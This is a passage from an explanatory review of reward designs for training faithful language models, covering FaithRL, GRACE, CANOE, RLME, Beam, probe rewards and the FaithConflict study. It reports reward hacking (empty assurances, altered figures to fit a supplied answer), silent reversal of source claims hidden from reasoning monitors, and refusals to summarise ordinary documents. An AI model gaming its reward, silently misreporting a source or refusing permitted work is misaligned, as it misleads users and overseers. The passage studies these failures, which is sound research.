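FaithRL also cut the share of unsupported sentences in the DeepSeek model's reasoning on news questions, from 21.0% to 7.5% when the answer was right and from 40.6% to 13.9% when it was wrong.

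With the step scores alone, without the second continuations, only 67.2% of the DeepSeek model's answers had support, barely more than before training. When Qwen3-8B, instead of HHEM, scored the steps, support for the Qwen3 model's answers fell to 83.4%, lower than with no training. The model also learned a shortcut, writing sentences that were correct but added nothing, so Nie and colleagues had to penalise repetition.

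That shortcut supports a warning in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that models can exploit step rewards. The guide also notes that DeepSeek-R1 learned to solve mathematics and coding problems without them. But success at mathematics shows only that rewarding answers can produce right answers, not that each step is faithful to a source.

Results from *GRACE*, the benchmark that tests every step of a model's reasoning, are more mixed. In its test set, 49.5% of the responses with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer, although the set deliberately includes difficult cases. The paper then trains three sizes of Qwen3. The table shows the average share of faithful steps, as judged by Qwen3.5-27B.

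| Parameters | Untrained | Reward for answers only | Answers and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

Rewarding only answers lowered faithfulness in the smallest and largest models but not in the middle one. Adding a reward for steps helped all three, though by only 1 to 3 points in the two larger models. These gains may partly reflect models learning to satisfy Qwen3.5-27B in particular, since it measured the gains and was also one of the three judges whose verdicts trained the step checker. The gains were similar with a second judge, Gemma-4-31B, but another Gemma model had also helped to label the steps.

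The two methods need different labels. FaithRL takes correct answers from two existing question-answering datasets and uses HHEM to judge the steps. Nie and colleagues had people label 200 responses, but only to measure HHEM's accuracy. For *GRACE*, three language models labelled the steps, and the checker was trained on 6,915 responses on which the models largely agreed. People labelled only the 437 responses in the test set. Neither method marks which part of the passage supports which step.

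Neither study tested CANOE itself. Its counterfactual passages should prevent some of the problem, because a model that relies on its memory will usually get the answer wrong. They don't help when a model misreads the passage but still gives the right answer.

### Passages that lack the answer

Every passage in CANOE's training data contains the answer, so a model that says the passage doesn't give one never earns the reward for a correct short answer. A wrong guess scores no worse, and a right one earns the reward. Si and colleagues didn't measure the effect on guessing, since they used only the counterfactual part of FaithEval, not the part with unanswerable questions. The same problem affects systems that search for their own sources. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers mostly train these with a reward of 1 for matching the correct answer and 0 for anything else.

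*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* measures this directly with its benchmark of paired passages, PFaithBench. Of the 39 models tested, 35 were more likely to answer when the passage lacked the answer than to refuse when the passage contained it. Llama 3.1 8B answered 49% of the questions whose passage lacked the answer and refused 9% of those whose passage contained it. The researchers suggest that one cause is training on correct answers alone, which treats a justified refusal as an error.

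They then trained models with GRPO and a reward that depends on the passage:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage contains the key information | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| The passage lacks it | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Under this reward, a correct answer from memory is as bad as a wrong one if the passage doesn't support it. Suppose the model thinks that the passage contains the information with probability *q*, and that it would then answer correctly with probability *p*. Answering earns $qp-(1-q)$ on average and refusing earns $(1-q)-q$, so answering is better only if

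$$q>\frac{2}{3+p}.$$

A model that always finds the answer when it is there should answer if *q* is above 0.5, and one that finds it half the time should answer only if *q* is above 0.57. With CANOE's reward for short answers, answering is never worse than refusing, whatever *q* is.

The reward works only if the training data prevents shortcuts. CANOE trains Llama 3.1 on some questions that need one passage and others that need several, and varies which of them come with sufficient evidence.

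| Training data | Several passages: answers without evidence | Several passages: refuses despite evidence | One passage: answers without evidence | One passage: refuses despite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Evidence only for several-passage questions | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Evidence only for one-passage questions | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
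| Both versions of every question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

In the two middle rows, the model learned to recognise the type of question and largely ignored whether the evidence was there. Training on both versions of each question prevented this. The proportion of training passages that contained the answer also mattered. When all of them did, as in CANOE, both Llama models answered every test question, including the unanswerable ones. That result may overstate the risk for CANOE, whose reward scores a refusal's short answer 0 rather than −1.

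To apply this reward, a program has to know whether each passage is sufficient. A sufficiency label describes the source, so it is an input-side annotation even when a program produces it. For questions that need several passages, the researchers used two datasets with supporting facts already marked, and replaced one supporting passage with an irrelevant one. Those marks are alignments because they link an answer to the parts of the source that support it. For the other questions, Qwen3-32B rewrote each passage to remove or blur the supporting information, which is possible only if the answer is already known.

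The rewriting is also unreliable. Two postgraduates checked the test passages and kept 762 of 1,000 ordinary ones and 791 of 1,000 counterfactual ones, rejecting those that still supported an answer. Nobody checked the training passages. If the rewriting failed equally often in training, nearly a quarter of the one-passage examples marked as insufficient still contained the answer, and the reward penalized the model for giving it.

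*GRACE* by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), which is not the step benchmark of the same name, depends on similar marks. Its program either ensures that a question's supporting passages are among the search results or replaces them with distracting ones. The model then has to declare whether the evidence is sufficient. A wrong declaration earns only the 0.5 points for correct formatting, and a correct one earns 1.5. If the evidence is sufficient, the model can earn more by quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer. The program needs the supporting passages and sentences for each answer, which it takes from annotated datasets, although Zhao and colleagues describe their training data as made "without manual annotation".

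CANOE's approach could produce pairs of passages, one sufficient to answer a question and one not, without existing annotations. For example, GPT-4o could write one passage about Super Mario that states the country of origin and another that omits it. The facts used to write each passage would determine whether it is labelled sufficient, just as they determine the answers in CANOE. But a passage that omits the country might still mention a Japanese developer or a launch in Tokyo, so these passages would need checking for clues to the answer.

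## A language model's verdict as the reward: RLME and Beam

A language model can judge the whole of a long answer, while a program that matches words can only check it for known facts. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) use this judgement as a reward in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (RLME). They write general questions that apply to every example in a dataset, such as "Is the answer correct?", and reward the model for outputs to which an evaluator would reply "yes". The evaluator can be another language model or the model being trained.

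### From a question to a reward

For a prompt *x* and an output *y*, evaluator *j* gives the desired reply to question *k* with probability $p_{j,k}$. The reward is

$$R=\sum_{j,k}v_j\,w_k\,\log p_{j,k}.$$

The researchers choose both sets of weights, $v_j$ for the evaluators and $w_k$ for the questions. With one evaluator and one question, the reward has the same form as Roit and colleagues' entailment reward, but it uses a general language model instead of a classifier trained on labelled pairs.

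For example, one evaluator could check an output against the altered passage that places Super Mario's origin in South Korea and doesn't mention sales. It answers two equally weighted questions: whether the passage supports the answer, and whether the output uses only information from the passage. The probabilities of "yes" below are made up.

| Output | Supported? | Only the passage? | Reward | Advantage |
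|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario comes from South Korea. | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.16 | +2.23 |
| Super Mario comes from South Korea and has sold 90 million copies there. | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1.71 | +0.68 |
| Super Mario comes from Japan. | 0.05 | 0.10 | −5.30 | −2.91 |

The advantage is the reward minus the group average, as in GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation. CANOE would give the first two outputs the same score, but here the invented sales figure lowers the score by about 1.6. That output still has a positive advantage because the third one is so much worse. The penalty also depends on the evaluator detecting the invented figure.

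### The faithfulness experiment

To test RLME on faithfulness, Rentschler and Roberts took 200 examples from each of eight reading-comprehension datasets. Each example has a passage, a question and a short answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, in two runs. One rewarded only exact matches with the labelled answer. The other added RLME's reward, with the model as its own evaluator, after rescaling the two rewards so that neither would dominate.

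They then tested both models on new questions from the same datasets and on 300 of FaithEval's counterfactual questions, whose passages support a false claim.

| Training | Eight datasets, average | DROP (one of the eight) | FaithEval, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 33.3% | 28.2% |
| Labelled answers | 62.1% | 50.7% | 61.8% |
| Labelled answers and RLME | 57.0% | 24.2% | 70.4% |

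Adding RLME raised the FaithEval score by 8.6 points, although the training data contained no FaithEval passages. With 300 questions, chance could explain a difference of 7 or 8 points, so the gain is only just convincing. Performance on the other datasets fell by 5 points. Nearly two thirds of that loss came from DROP, where questions often require a calculation. A calculated answer may not appear in the passage, so the evaluator could have rejected correct answers as unsupported, but the paper doesn't examine this.

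The experiment doesn't support Rentschler and Roberts's conclusion that better faithfulness "can be obtained without labels", because both runs rewarded matches with labelled answers and neither used RLME alone. RLME's own reward also used the labels. In addition to answering two questions about the passage, the evaluator was given the correct answer and asked whether the output matched it. The labelled-answer reward alone produced 34 of the 42 points of improvement over the untrained model.

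An experiment on mathematics gives stronger evidence that the wording of the evaluator's question can change a model's behaviour. During training, each prompt contained the correct answer, which the researchers replaced with a random number at test time. Models rewarded for correct answers had learned to justify whatever number the prompt supplied. One correctly worked out that a program had 366 downloads, then changed a month's figure from 126 to 300 to reach the 540 in the prompt. When the evaluator instead judged whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer, the trained model solved over 80% of the problems despite the wrong numbers. An evaluator's question like this could also cover the steps before an answer, which CANOE's rewards ignore.

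### Reward hacking in mathematics

Rentschler and Roberts trained a model for longer on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The model judged its own solutions by answering the single question "Is the answer correct?" and had no access to the true answers. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model rewarded using the true answers. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the evaluator made little difference.

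With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and to add empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one problem, Danny has ordered $15 worth of food and needs $18 for free delivery. The model gave the answer 12 before calculating anything, then put the total at $18 and wrote that 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. RLME's loss has no drift penalty to discourage the model from moving this far from its original writing.

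Using several evaluators didn't prevent the collapse. The researchers averaged the model's own verdicts with those of frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. This made the reward smoother, but the model again produced formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. The evaluators seem to have shared a tendency to agree with confident text, so averaging their verdicts didn't cancel their mistakes.

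Giving the evaluator the correct number before it judged the solution worked much better. Accuracy remained stable when 10% of prompts included the number and declined only slightly when 1% did.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness. The size of the penalties may also explain why so few known answers were enough. Suppose an honest solution gets a "yes" with probability 0.90 and a wrong one with empty assurances gets 0.99. The wrong solution then earns about 0.1 more on an ordinary prompt. If the evaluator is given the true answer, it might give the wrong solution 0.0001 and a correct one 0.99, a difference of about 9.2. One such prompt in 100 nearly cancels the gain from the other 99. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would remove most of this effect, so a developer using it might need more known answers.

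### Whether known answers would protect a faithfulness reward

In mathematics, the evaluator only has to compare the model's answer with the correct number. A summary can't be checked this way, because many different summaries of an article are faithful and the reference may itself contain unsupported details. The nearest equivalent is a set of outputs in which people have marked each claim as supported or not, but those labels don't cover the new outputs the model produces during training. A known fact, as in CANOE, can be checked in any output but covers only one claim. Rentschler and Roberts' faithfulness experiment used the correct answer for every example, so it doesn't test using labels for only a small share of examples either.

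In mathematics, the shortcuts led to wrong answers, so checking against the correct answers would catch them. But the copied and empty sentences that Pham and colleagues observed usually are supported, so the model could keep using them even with a perfect judge of support. Three ways of training on support raised the average reward from 83.5 to between 90 and 93, but when two LLM judges compared whole answers, the trained models won only 31% to 50% of the comparisons with the untrained one.

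The reward therefore also has to measure whether the text does what the user requested. RLME allows this because a developer can add another question. In the mathematics experiments, adding a question about length nearly halved the length of the solutions without a significant loss of accuracy. However, the evaluator received the exact number of characters, so length was much easier to judge than whether a summary covers the important points.

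### Beam: judges in a full training pipeline

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI developer Reflection used judges of both support and usefulness to train Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters and public weights. Reflection trained one model for coding and other multi-step tasks and a second for safety, accuracy and helpfulness, then trained Beam to imitate both. The second model's training included two kinds of faithfulness task.

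The first kind pairs Wikipedia articles and web pages with requests for long answers. A language model writes the requests, which range from summaries to lists of advantages and disadvantages. For longer inputs, a program combines 2 to 40 documents on the same topic. Half of the requests for these collections require gathering or comparing scattered information, and the other half require a chain of four to seven steps, such as finding dates, calculating intervals and ranking the results.

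One judge then checks whether the source supports every claim in the response, and another checks whether the response addresses every part of the request. Reflection adapted this scheme from FACTS Grounding. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the rules and gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The response "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to the financial report but gives no reason for the fall. FACTS Grounding counts such a response as inaccurate, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* keeps this rule.

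The second judge should therefore discourage evasive or nearly empty responses. Beam's explicit penalty for empty answers applies to a different task, in which the model answers factual questions from memory. That task gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for admitting ignorance and 0 for a wrong answer. An earlier version had five levels and scored a confident correct answer above a hedged one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident one. The judge inferred confidence from wording, and the model learned to exploit this.

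None of this requires labelled documents, but it does require reliable judges. When Jacovi and colleagues compared three judges from 2024 with human labels, the judges accepted between 32% and 56% of the responses that contained an unsupported claim, even with their best prompts. Newer judges may do better, but Reflection warns that judges become less reliable as the input grows.

For this reason, the second kind of task doesn't use judges. It starts from a database, where a query can compute the answer and identify the facts behind it. A program turns those facts into documents and mixes them with irrelevant ones. For example, the query might find which depot handled the most deliveries in March, and the model would have to work that out from hundreds of delivery notes. As in CANOE, the answer exists before the text, so a simple rule can score the response. But checking the final answer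 doesn't show whether a long explanation around it is faithful.

Reflection reports that Beam scored 67% on LongBench v2, against 50.1% for human experts. The human figure appears to be a mistake. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) reports 53.7% for the experts and 50.1% for the best model that answered without first writing out its reasoning. Beam's lead is therefore about 13 points, not 17. The human score is also a low baseline, because the experts could give up after 15 minutes, and annotators had to revise any question that an expert answered correctly within three minutes.

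More importantly, LongBench v2 consists of 503 multiple-choice questions about long texts such as novels, legal documents and code, so it doesn't measure faithfulness in writing. A model could find and combine information well enough to score highly and still add unsupported details to a summary. Reflection also doesn't compare Beam with a version trained without the two faithfulness tasks, so the result doesn't show how much those tasks contributed.

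### Predicting and catching shortcuts

A developer can sometimes predict which shortcut will spread. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply how often the starting model produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In a training step with 256 responses, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and is wrongly accepted 60% of the time earns about three rewards. One that appears in 0.5% and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time earns about one. The first should spread sooner, although the judge is more likely to accept the second when it appears.

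In all 12 of Lyu and colleagues' main runs where a model exploited a judge, the pattern with the highest product spread first. The judge's error rate alone identified that pattern in only six. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where a response that uses a trick may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. The researchers had to add the patterns to earlier training data because the model almost never produced them naturally. Copying, by contrast, is already common and nearly always passes, so the same reasoning predicts that it will spread early.

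Reflection uses a related formula:

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi).$$

Here π is the share of responses that show a behaviour, and *L* is its log-odds, $\log(\pi/(1-\pi))$. The advantage *g* is how many standard deviations the behaviour's reward is above that of the alternatives, and κη is a constant fitted on one earlier run. A behaviour spreads if *g* is positive and declines if *g* is negative. Very rare behaviours change slowly, so a shortcut can go unnoticed early in training. Reflection measured π and *g* before training and used the predictions to adjust rewards that would have encouraged unwanted behaviour, such as unnecessary formatting.

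Such predictions cover only the behaviours a developer thought to measure. In Beam's training for helpful conversation, an early version improved and then collapsed as the model exploited its reward. Reflection collected new human ratings every two weeks and concluded that only fresh ratings of the trained model's outputs reliably show when a reward and human preferences diverge. These ratings covered conversational quality rather than faithfulness, but a judge of faithfulness can diverge from human ratings in the same way.

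Other projects use different judges for training and evaluation. *MEMENTO* (2026), a system for processing long texts, screens answers for hedging, ambiguity, special symbols and excessive length, a step added after frequent reward hacking in early experiments. A second, larger judge measures final accuracy, so that errors peculiar to the training judge don't inflate the result. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) describes a judge that checks whether the cited documents support the reasoning and whether the reasoning leads to the answer. The paper compares the judge's verdicts with human annotations, which is a more direct test than agreement with another model.

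### Reading the reward from a model's activations

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) take the reward from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They train probes (small classifiers) on these activations to estimate whether a claim is false and whether a correction fixes it. They target factuality because the model answers from memory and has no source to follow.

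One probe finds the claims in an answer and another estimates how likely each is to be false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to keep, retract or correct it. Separate probes for retractions and corrections score the result, and the reward multiplies that score by ratings of whether the text is readable and on topic. During training, the probes use activations from a frozen copy of the starting model, because the model in training could otherwise raise its score by changing its activations instead of its claims.

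Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels that the probes need. It marked the claims in answers to questions from a set of about 20,000, checked them by web search, and judged sample corrections. The labels are therefore a larger model's verdicts, which the probes reproduce at lower cost. Scoring 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

On Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, as judged by Gemini. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors when it wrote without the probes. Another 35 came from inserting corrections during writing, which made the rest of the text more accurate, and 13 from the corrections themselves. Without the probes, the trained model made about as many claims as before, so it hadn't just learned to say less.

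When Prasad and colleagues generated 256 possible corrections for each error, choosing among them with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than choosing by Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Gemma's activations evidently contained information that its ratings didn't reflect. RLME also uses a model as its own evaluator, but it uses the probability of "yes" rather than a written rating, so it may lose less of that information. Prasad and colleagues didn't test this.

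A reward for factuality can work against faithfulness. It would accept a correct job title that the article never mentions, and it would penalise the answer "South Korea" even when the passage gives that as Super Mario's origin. A reward for faithfulness would need probes trained to predict whether the source supports each claim. An LLM judge could supply those labels without a web search, but the probes would learn the judge's errors.

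## When preference training makes models alter the source: FaithConflict

Factuality and faithfulness also conflict in ordinary chat model training, which rewards models for being truthful, safe and helpful. If a document states that a vaccine causes autism, a faithful summary has to report that claim. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* that models often soften, reframe or reverse such claims, in many cases without telling the reader. The researchers call this alignment-induced unfaithfulness because they trace it to the training that aligns a model with its developer's standards of conduct.

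Ordinary hallucination tests can miss these alterations. An entailment classifier could catch a reversed claim, because it contradicts the source, but would probably accept a softened one, since a document that says a study "confirmed" something also supports saying that the study "suggests" it. Zahraei and colleagues also point out that existing faithfulness benchmarks use harmless sources, which are unlikely to trigger such alterations.

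### Pairs of documents that differ in one claim

The FaithConflict dataset has 940 pairs of invented documents. The documents in a pair describe a large research project in the same words but report different conclusions. In one pair, the first document concludes that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden death, a claim that models accept. The second concludes that infants sleep most deeply and safely on their stomachs, which models reject. The documents average 264 words and have a formal style, so that only the claim should make a model less likely to accept them.

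The pairs include 386 on safety topics such as health misinformation and social stereotypes, 248 on facts or mathematics with no safety risk, and 306 on contested questions, such as whether the multiverse is a scientific hypothesis. The contested questions serve as a control because a model should not have learned a firm answer to them. The opposing documents conflict with what a model learned in training, as CANOE's counterfactual passages do, but safety training also teaches the model to resist many of their claims.

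Each model summarizes each document in one sentence, and an LLM judge sorts the summaries into eight types. The examples below are made up to fit the judge's instructions.

| Summary of the document on stomach sleeping | Type | Counts as faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| "A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs." | Faithful | Yes |
| The same sentence, followed by "[Note: this contradicts medical advice.]" | Separate disclaimer | Yes |
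| "A study claims that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs." | Hedging | No |
| "A study falsely concluded that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs." | Editorial label | No |
| The first sentence, followed by "However, infants are safer on their backs." | Appended correction | No |
| "This fictional study imagines that infants sleep safely on their stomachs." | Reframing | No |
| "I can't summarize this document." | Refusal | No |
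| "A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their backs." | Silent inversion | No |

A separate disclaimer counts as faithful because the reader learns both what the document says and that the model disagrees. If the model reverses a claim without saying so, the reader believes the opposite of what the document says and has no reason to check.

The main measure is the FaithGap, the percentage of faithful summaries for documents the model agrees with minus the percentage for documents it disagrees with. After DPO, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model faithfully summarized 909 of the 940 documents it agreed with (96.7%) but only 616 of those it disagreed with (65.5%), a FaithGap of 31.2 percentage points.

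The subtraction removes changes that a model would make regardless of the claim. Such changes are common. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the older models it tested changed the framing of ordinary product reviews and interviews in about 15% of summaries.

### Results by model

Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 versions of models from eight families. These included two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Tulu-3, OLMo-3, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse, along with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models now exist, so the figures don't show the current state of the problem. The last column shows the gap when the model had to reason step by step before summarizing.

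| Model | Faithful, agreeing documents | Faithful, opposing documents | FaithGap | FaithGap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 | 40.7 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 97.4% | 86.7% | 10.7 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 98.5% | 85.0% | 13.5 | 16.6 |
| Aya Expanse, 8 billion | 96.7% | 82.4% | 14.3 | 15.6 |
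| Aya Expanse, 32 billion | 96.2% | 75.1% | 21.1 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 83.2% | 15.8 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 | 32.1 |

All 22 versions had a gap on the direct prompt, a plain request for a summary. The gap ranged from 3.8 points, for a Tulu-3 model with only supervised fine-tuning and no safety data, to 32.3 for Claude. It averaged 30.7 points on safety topics, 16.8 on facts and mathematics, and close to zero on contested questions. Models therefore altered claims mainly when the claims contradicted their firm beliefs, even on harmless subjects.

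The finished version of the larger model had a wider gap in all five families with two sizes. Zahraei and colleagues call this a "reverse scaling law", which is a strong term for a comparison of two sizes per family. The pattern did not hold for Tulu-3 after supervised fine-tuning alone, when the larger model had a smaller gap than the 8-billion-parameter one (4.2 points against 6.3). Differences between families can also outweigh size, as the finished 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model had a gap of 23.2 points, compared with 13.5 for the larger Gemma.

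Models with similar FaithGaps can mislead readers to very different degrees. On opposing safety documents, the larger Tulu-3 model silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of summaries after DPO. Claude did so in only 1.3%, but it refused to summarize 46.6% of the documents. A refusal is unhelpful, but it doesn't mislead readers about what the document says. Claude has the largest FaithGap, but that doesn't mean it misled readers most, because the measure counts both reversals and refusals as failures.

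### Which training stage widens the gap

The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 released a version of each model after every stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3, 8 billion | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3, 70 billion | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
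| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3, 32 billion | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models, and the last stage changed it little. For the larger Tulu-3 model, the share of faithful summaries of opposing safety documents fell from 90.9% to 36.3%.

Zahraei and colleagues report that after DPO, silent inversion in these documents rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, and visible hedging rose from 2.3% to 4.9%. They write that DPO replaces visible hedging with silent inversion, which doesn't quite fit these figures. Silent inversion was already more common than hedging, and DPO seems to have greatly increased it rather than swapped one fault for the other.

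The effect of DPO also depends on the task. In a second test, models had to say whether the document supported its own claim. The larger Tulu-3 model already had a gap of 34.1 points after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO raised it only to 37.5. When the models answered a question about the document's conclusion, DPO raised the larger model's gap from 13.0 to 35.1 but lowered the smaller model's from 26.3 to 23.2. Some models were therefore overriding the source before DPO, even though their summaries rarely showed it.

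### How well the preference data explains the gap

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference pairs cause the problem. If people or models choose the more "harmless and helpful" of two texts, they may reject a faithful summary of an objectionable document. DPO would then teach the model that repeating a bad claim is worse than misreporting it. The DPO loss itself doesn't favour either behaviour, and both Ye and colleagues and Lakara and colleagues used it to make summaries more faithful. The explanation therefore depends on what the pairs contain, but Zahraei and colleagues didn't count how many training pairs reject a faithful summary for this reason.

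The Tulu-3 developers' disclosures only partly fit the explanation. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and the response with the highest average became the preferred one. GPT-4o did not rate harmlessness, but it could still have marked down an accurate summary of a false claim as untruthful. The process adapts an earlier one called UltraFeedback, whose instructions for writing responses appear in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026). One instruction calls for answers "faithful to factual knowledge as well as given contexts", without specifying which takes priority when they conflict.

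To test the role of safety training directly, Zahraei and colleagues trained one set of 8-billion-parameter models on all of the Tulu-3 data and another on what remained after a language model filtered out responses with refusals, warnings or other safety behaviour. The safety score in the table is an average over standard safety tests.

| Training | Safety score | FaithGap, safety topics | FaithGap, facts and mathematics | FaithGap, overall |
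|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all data | 88.2 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| Fine-tuning, no safety data | 49.6 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO, all data | 80.1 | 40.4 | 20.8 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO, no safety data | 48.4 | 32.9 | 25.0 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data narrowed the final gap on safety topics by 7.5 points, which supports the view that safety training contributes to it. Most of the gap remained, however, although Zahraei and colleagues call safety training "a primary driver" on these topics. DPO widened the gap on safety topics by 23.3 points with the safety data and by 18.0 without it, so more than three quarters of DPO's effect came from something other than that data. One possible cause is training on true answers, because the filter deliberately kept responses that only corrected a factual error.

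A test of the Tulu-3 reward model, which scores responses according to learned preferences, also gives mixed support. Zahraei and colleagues used templates to write a faithful and an unfaithful response to each document. The model scored the faithful one higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on safety topics, but in only 23.1% on false everyday facts.

These preferences don't match the trained model's behaviour well. The reward model scored the faithful response higher in about 86% of pairs on social stereotypes, but the finished 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model summarized only 50.0% of those documents faithfully. It did better on false everyday facts (67.3%), where the reward model favoured unfaithful responses. DPO doesn't use a reward model, so these scores are only indirect evidence about the preference pairs used in training. A second comparison, using responses that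 models had actually written, found no significant preference either way on safety topics.

The most direct test was to change the preference pairs. Starting from the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model, Zahraei and colleagues repeated DPO with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred text was a faithful summary of an opposing document. The gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released DPO model under the same conditions, so different preference data can avoid much of the damage.

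However, the fine-tuned model had a gap of only 6.3 points before either version of DPO. It summarized 88.4% of opposing documents faithfully, compared with 86.7% after training on the new pairs. Training that explicitly favoured faithful summaries therefore didn't improve on the fine-tuned model for the documents it was meant to help with. If mislabelled pairs were the whole explanation, correcting them should have worked better. The original DPO stage also used more pairs, about 271,000, which could account for some of the difference between the two DPO models. Zahraei and colleagues didn't measure whether the new model lost safety or general ability.

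### Reasoning and instructions as remedies

Asking a model to reason before it summarized widened the gap in 17 of the 22 versions. The largest increase was in the larger Llama, from 26.1 to 40.7 points. The gap narrowed in the four Tulu-3 versions whose training had included DPO.

With reasoning, Claude faithfully summarized 42.4% of the documents it agreed with and 10.3% of the others. The gap stayed almost the same, but only because Claude became less faithful to both kinds of document. It typically reasoned that a document was misinformation and used this to justify not reporting the claim. GPT-4o's most common fault was to discuss the document's structure without ever mentioning that it was changing the claim, so a developer who monitored its reasoning would see nothing wrong.

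Zahraei and colleagues also tried an instruction to report only what the document stated and add no "knowledge, opinion, or judgment". It raised faithfulness to opposing documents in ten of 15 versions, left one unchanged and lowered it in four. (The paper's text counts five as worse, but its table shows no change for one of them.) Claude improved from 66.7% to 75.5%, still far below its score on agreeing documents. The instruction nearly closed GPT-4o's gap, from 20.5 points to 3.6, although the model still sometimes reversed a claim.

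In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the instruction removed the disclaimers along with the corrections. The model's faithfulness on documents about social stereotypes fell from 86.9% to 60.6%, because it often altered the claim instead of adding a disclaimer. An instruction that allowed a separate note might have worked better, but Zahraei and colleagues didn't test one.

FaithConflict reports some success with changing a model's activations directly. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, activations differed consistently between opposing and agreeing documents. Adjusting the activations along a related direction raised faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 examples, but the benefit collapsed when the adjustment was about twice the best amount.

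### When a developer may want the model to intervene

A developer may have good reasons for not wanting a model to repeat a false health claim without comment. People can come across a summary without its source, and they may read "a large study confirmed" as the model's own endorsement. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, go further and argue that a model should stop when an otherwise harmless task contains dangerous material. They cite a professional code that requires translators to refuse texts that could harm the public interest. When they asked nine models to translate harmful passages, the output was harmful about half the time.

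Faithfulness can also lead a model to endorse dangerous treatments. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took reports of real medical trials and replaced the treatment with something else, such as heroin or mustard gas. They asked nine models whether the substitute worked. The models overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence and answered confidently, and none refused. Mo and colleagues conclude that models "arguably overemphasize" faithfulness, which seems to be the opposite of what Zahraei and colleagues found.

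The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. FaithConflict contains many well-known myths and stereotypes, which people probably often reject in the models' training data, whereas a trial of mustard gas as a medicine is absurd but unfamiliar. The questions also differ. Asking whether a treatment works invites the model's own judgement more than asking what a document claims does. Zahraei and colleagues similarly distinguish requests to report a source from requests for advice, and accept that a model should intervene when someone asks whether to drink bleach.

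When a summary reports false claims, a separate disclaimer largely meets the developer's concern without hiding what the source says. A disclaimer doesn't help with instructions for making a weapon, where repeating the content is itself the danger and an open refusal is safer. Under the study's narrow rule for disclaimers, a bracketed note that a claim is wrong counts as faithful, but a following sentence that begins "However" and corrects the same claim counts as a failure, even though both tell the reader what the source claims and that it is wrong. Claude added such follow-up corrections to 23.4% of its summaries of false facts and mathematics, so accepting any open correction would make Claude's gap smaller.

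### Invented documents and a single judge

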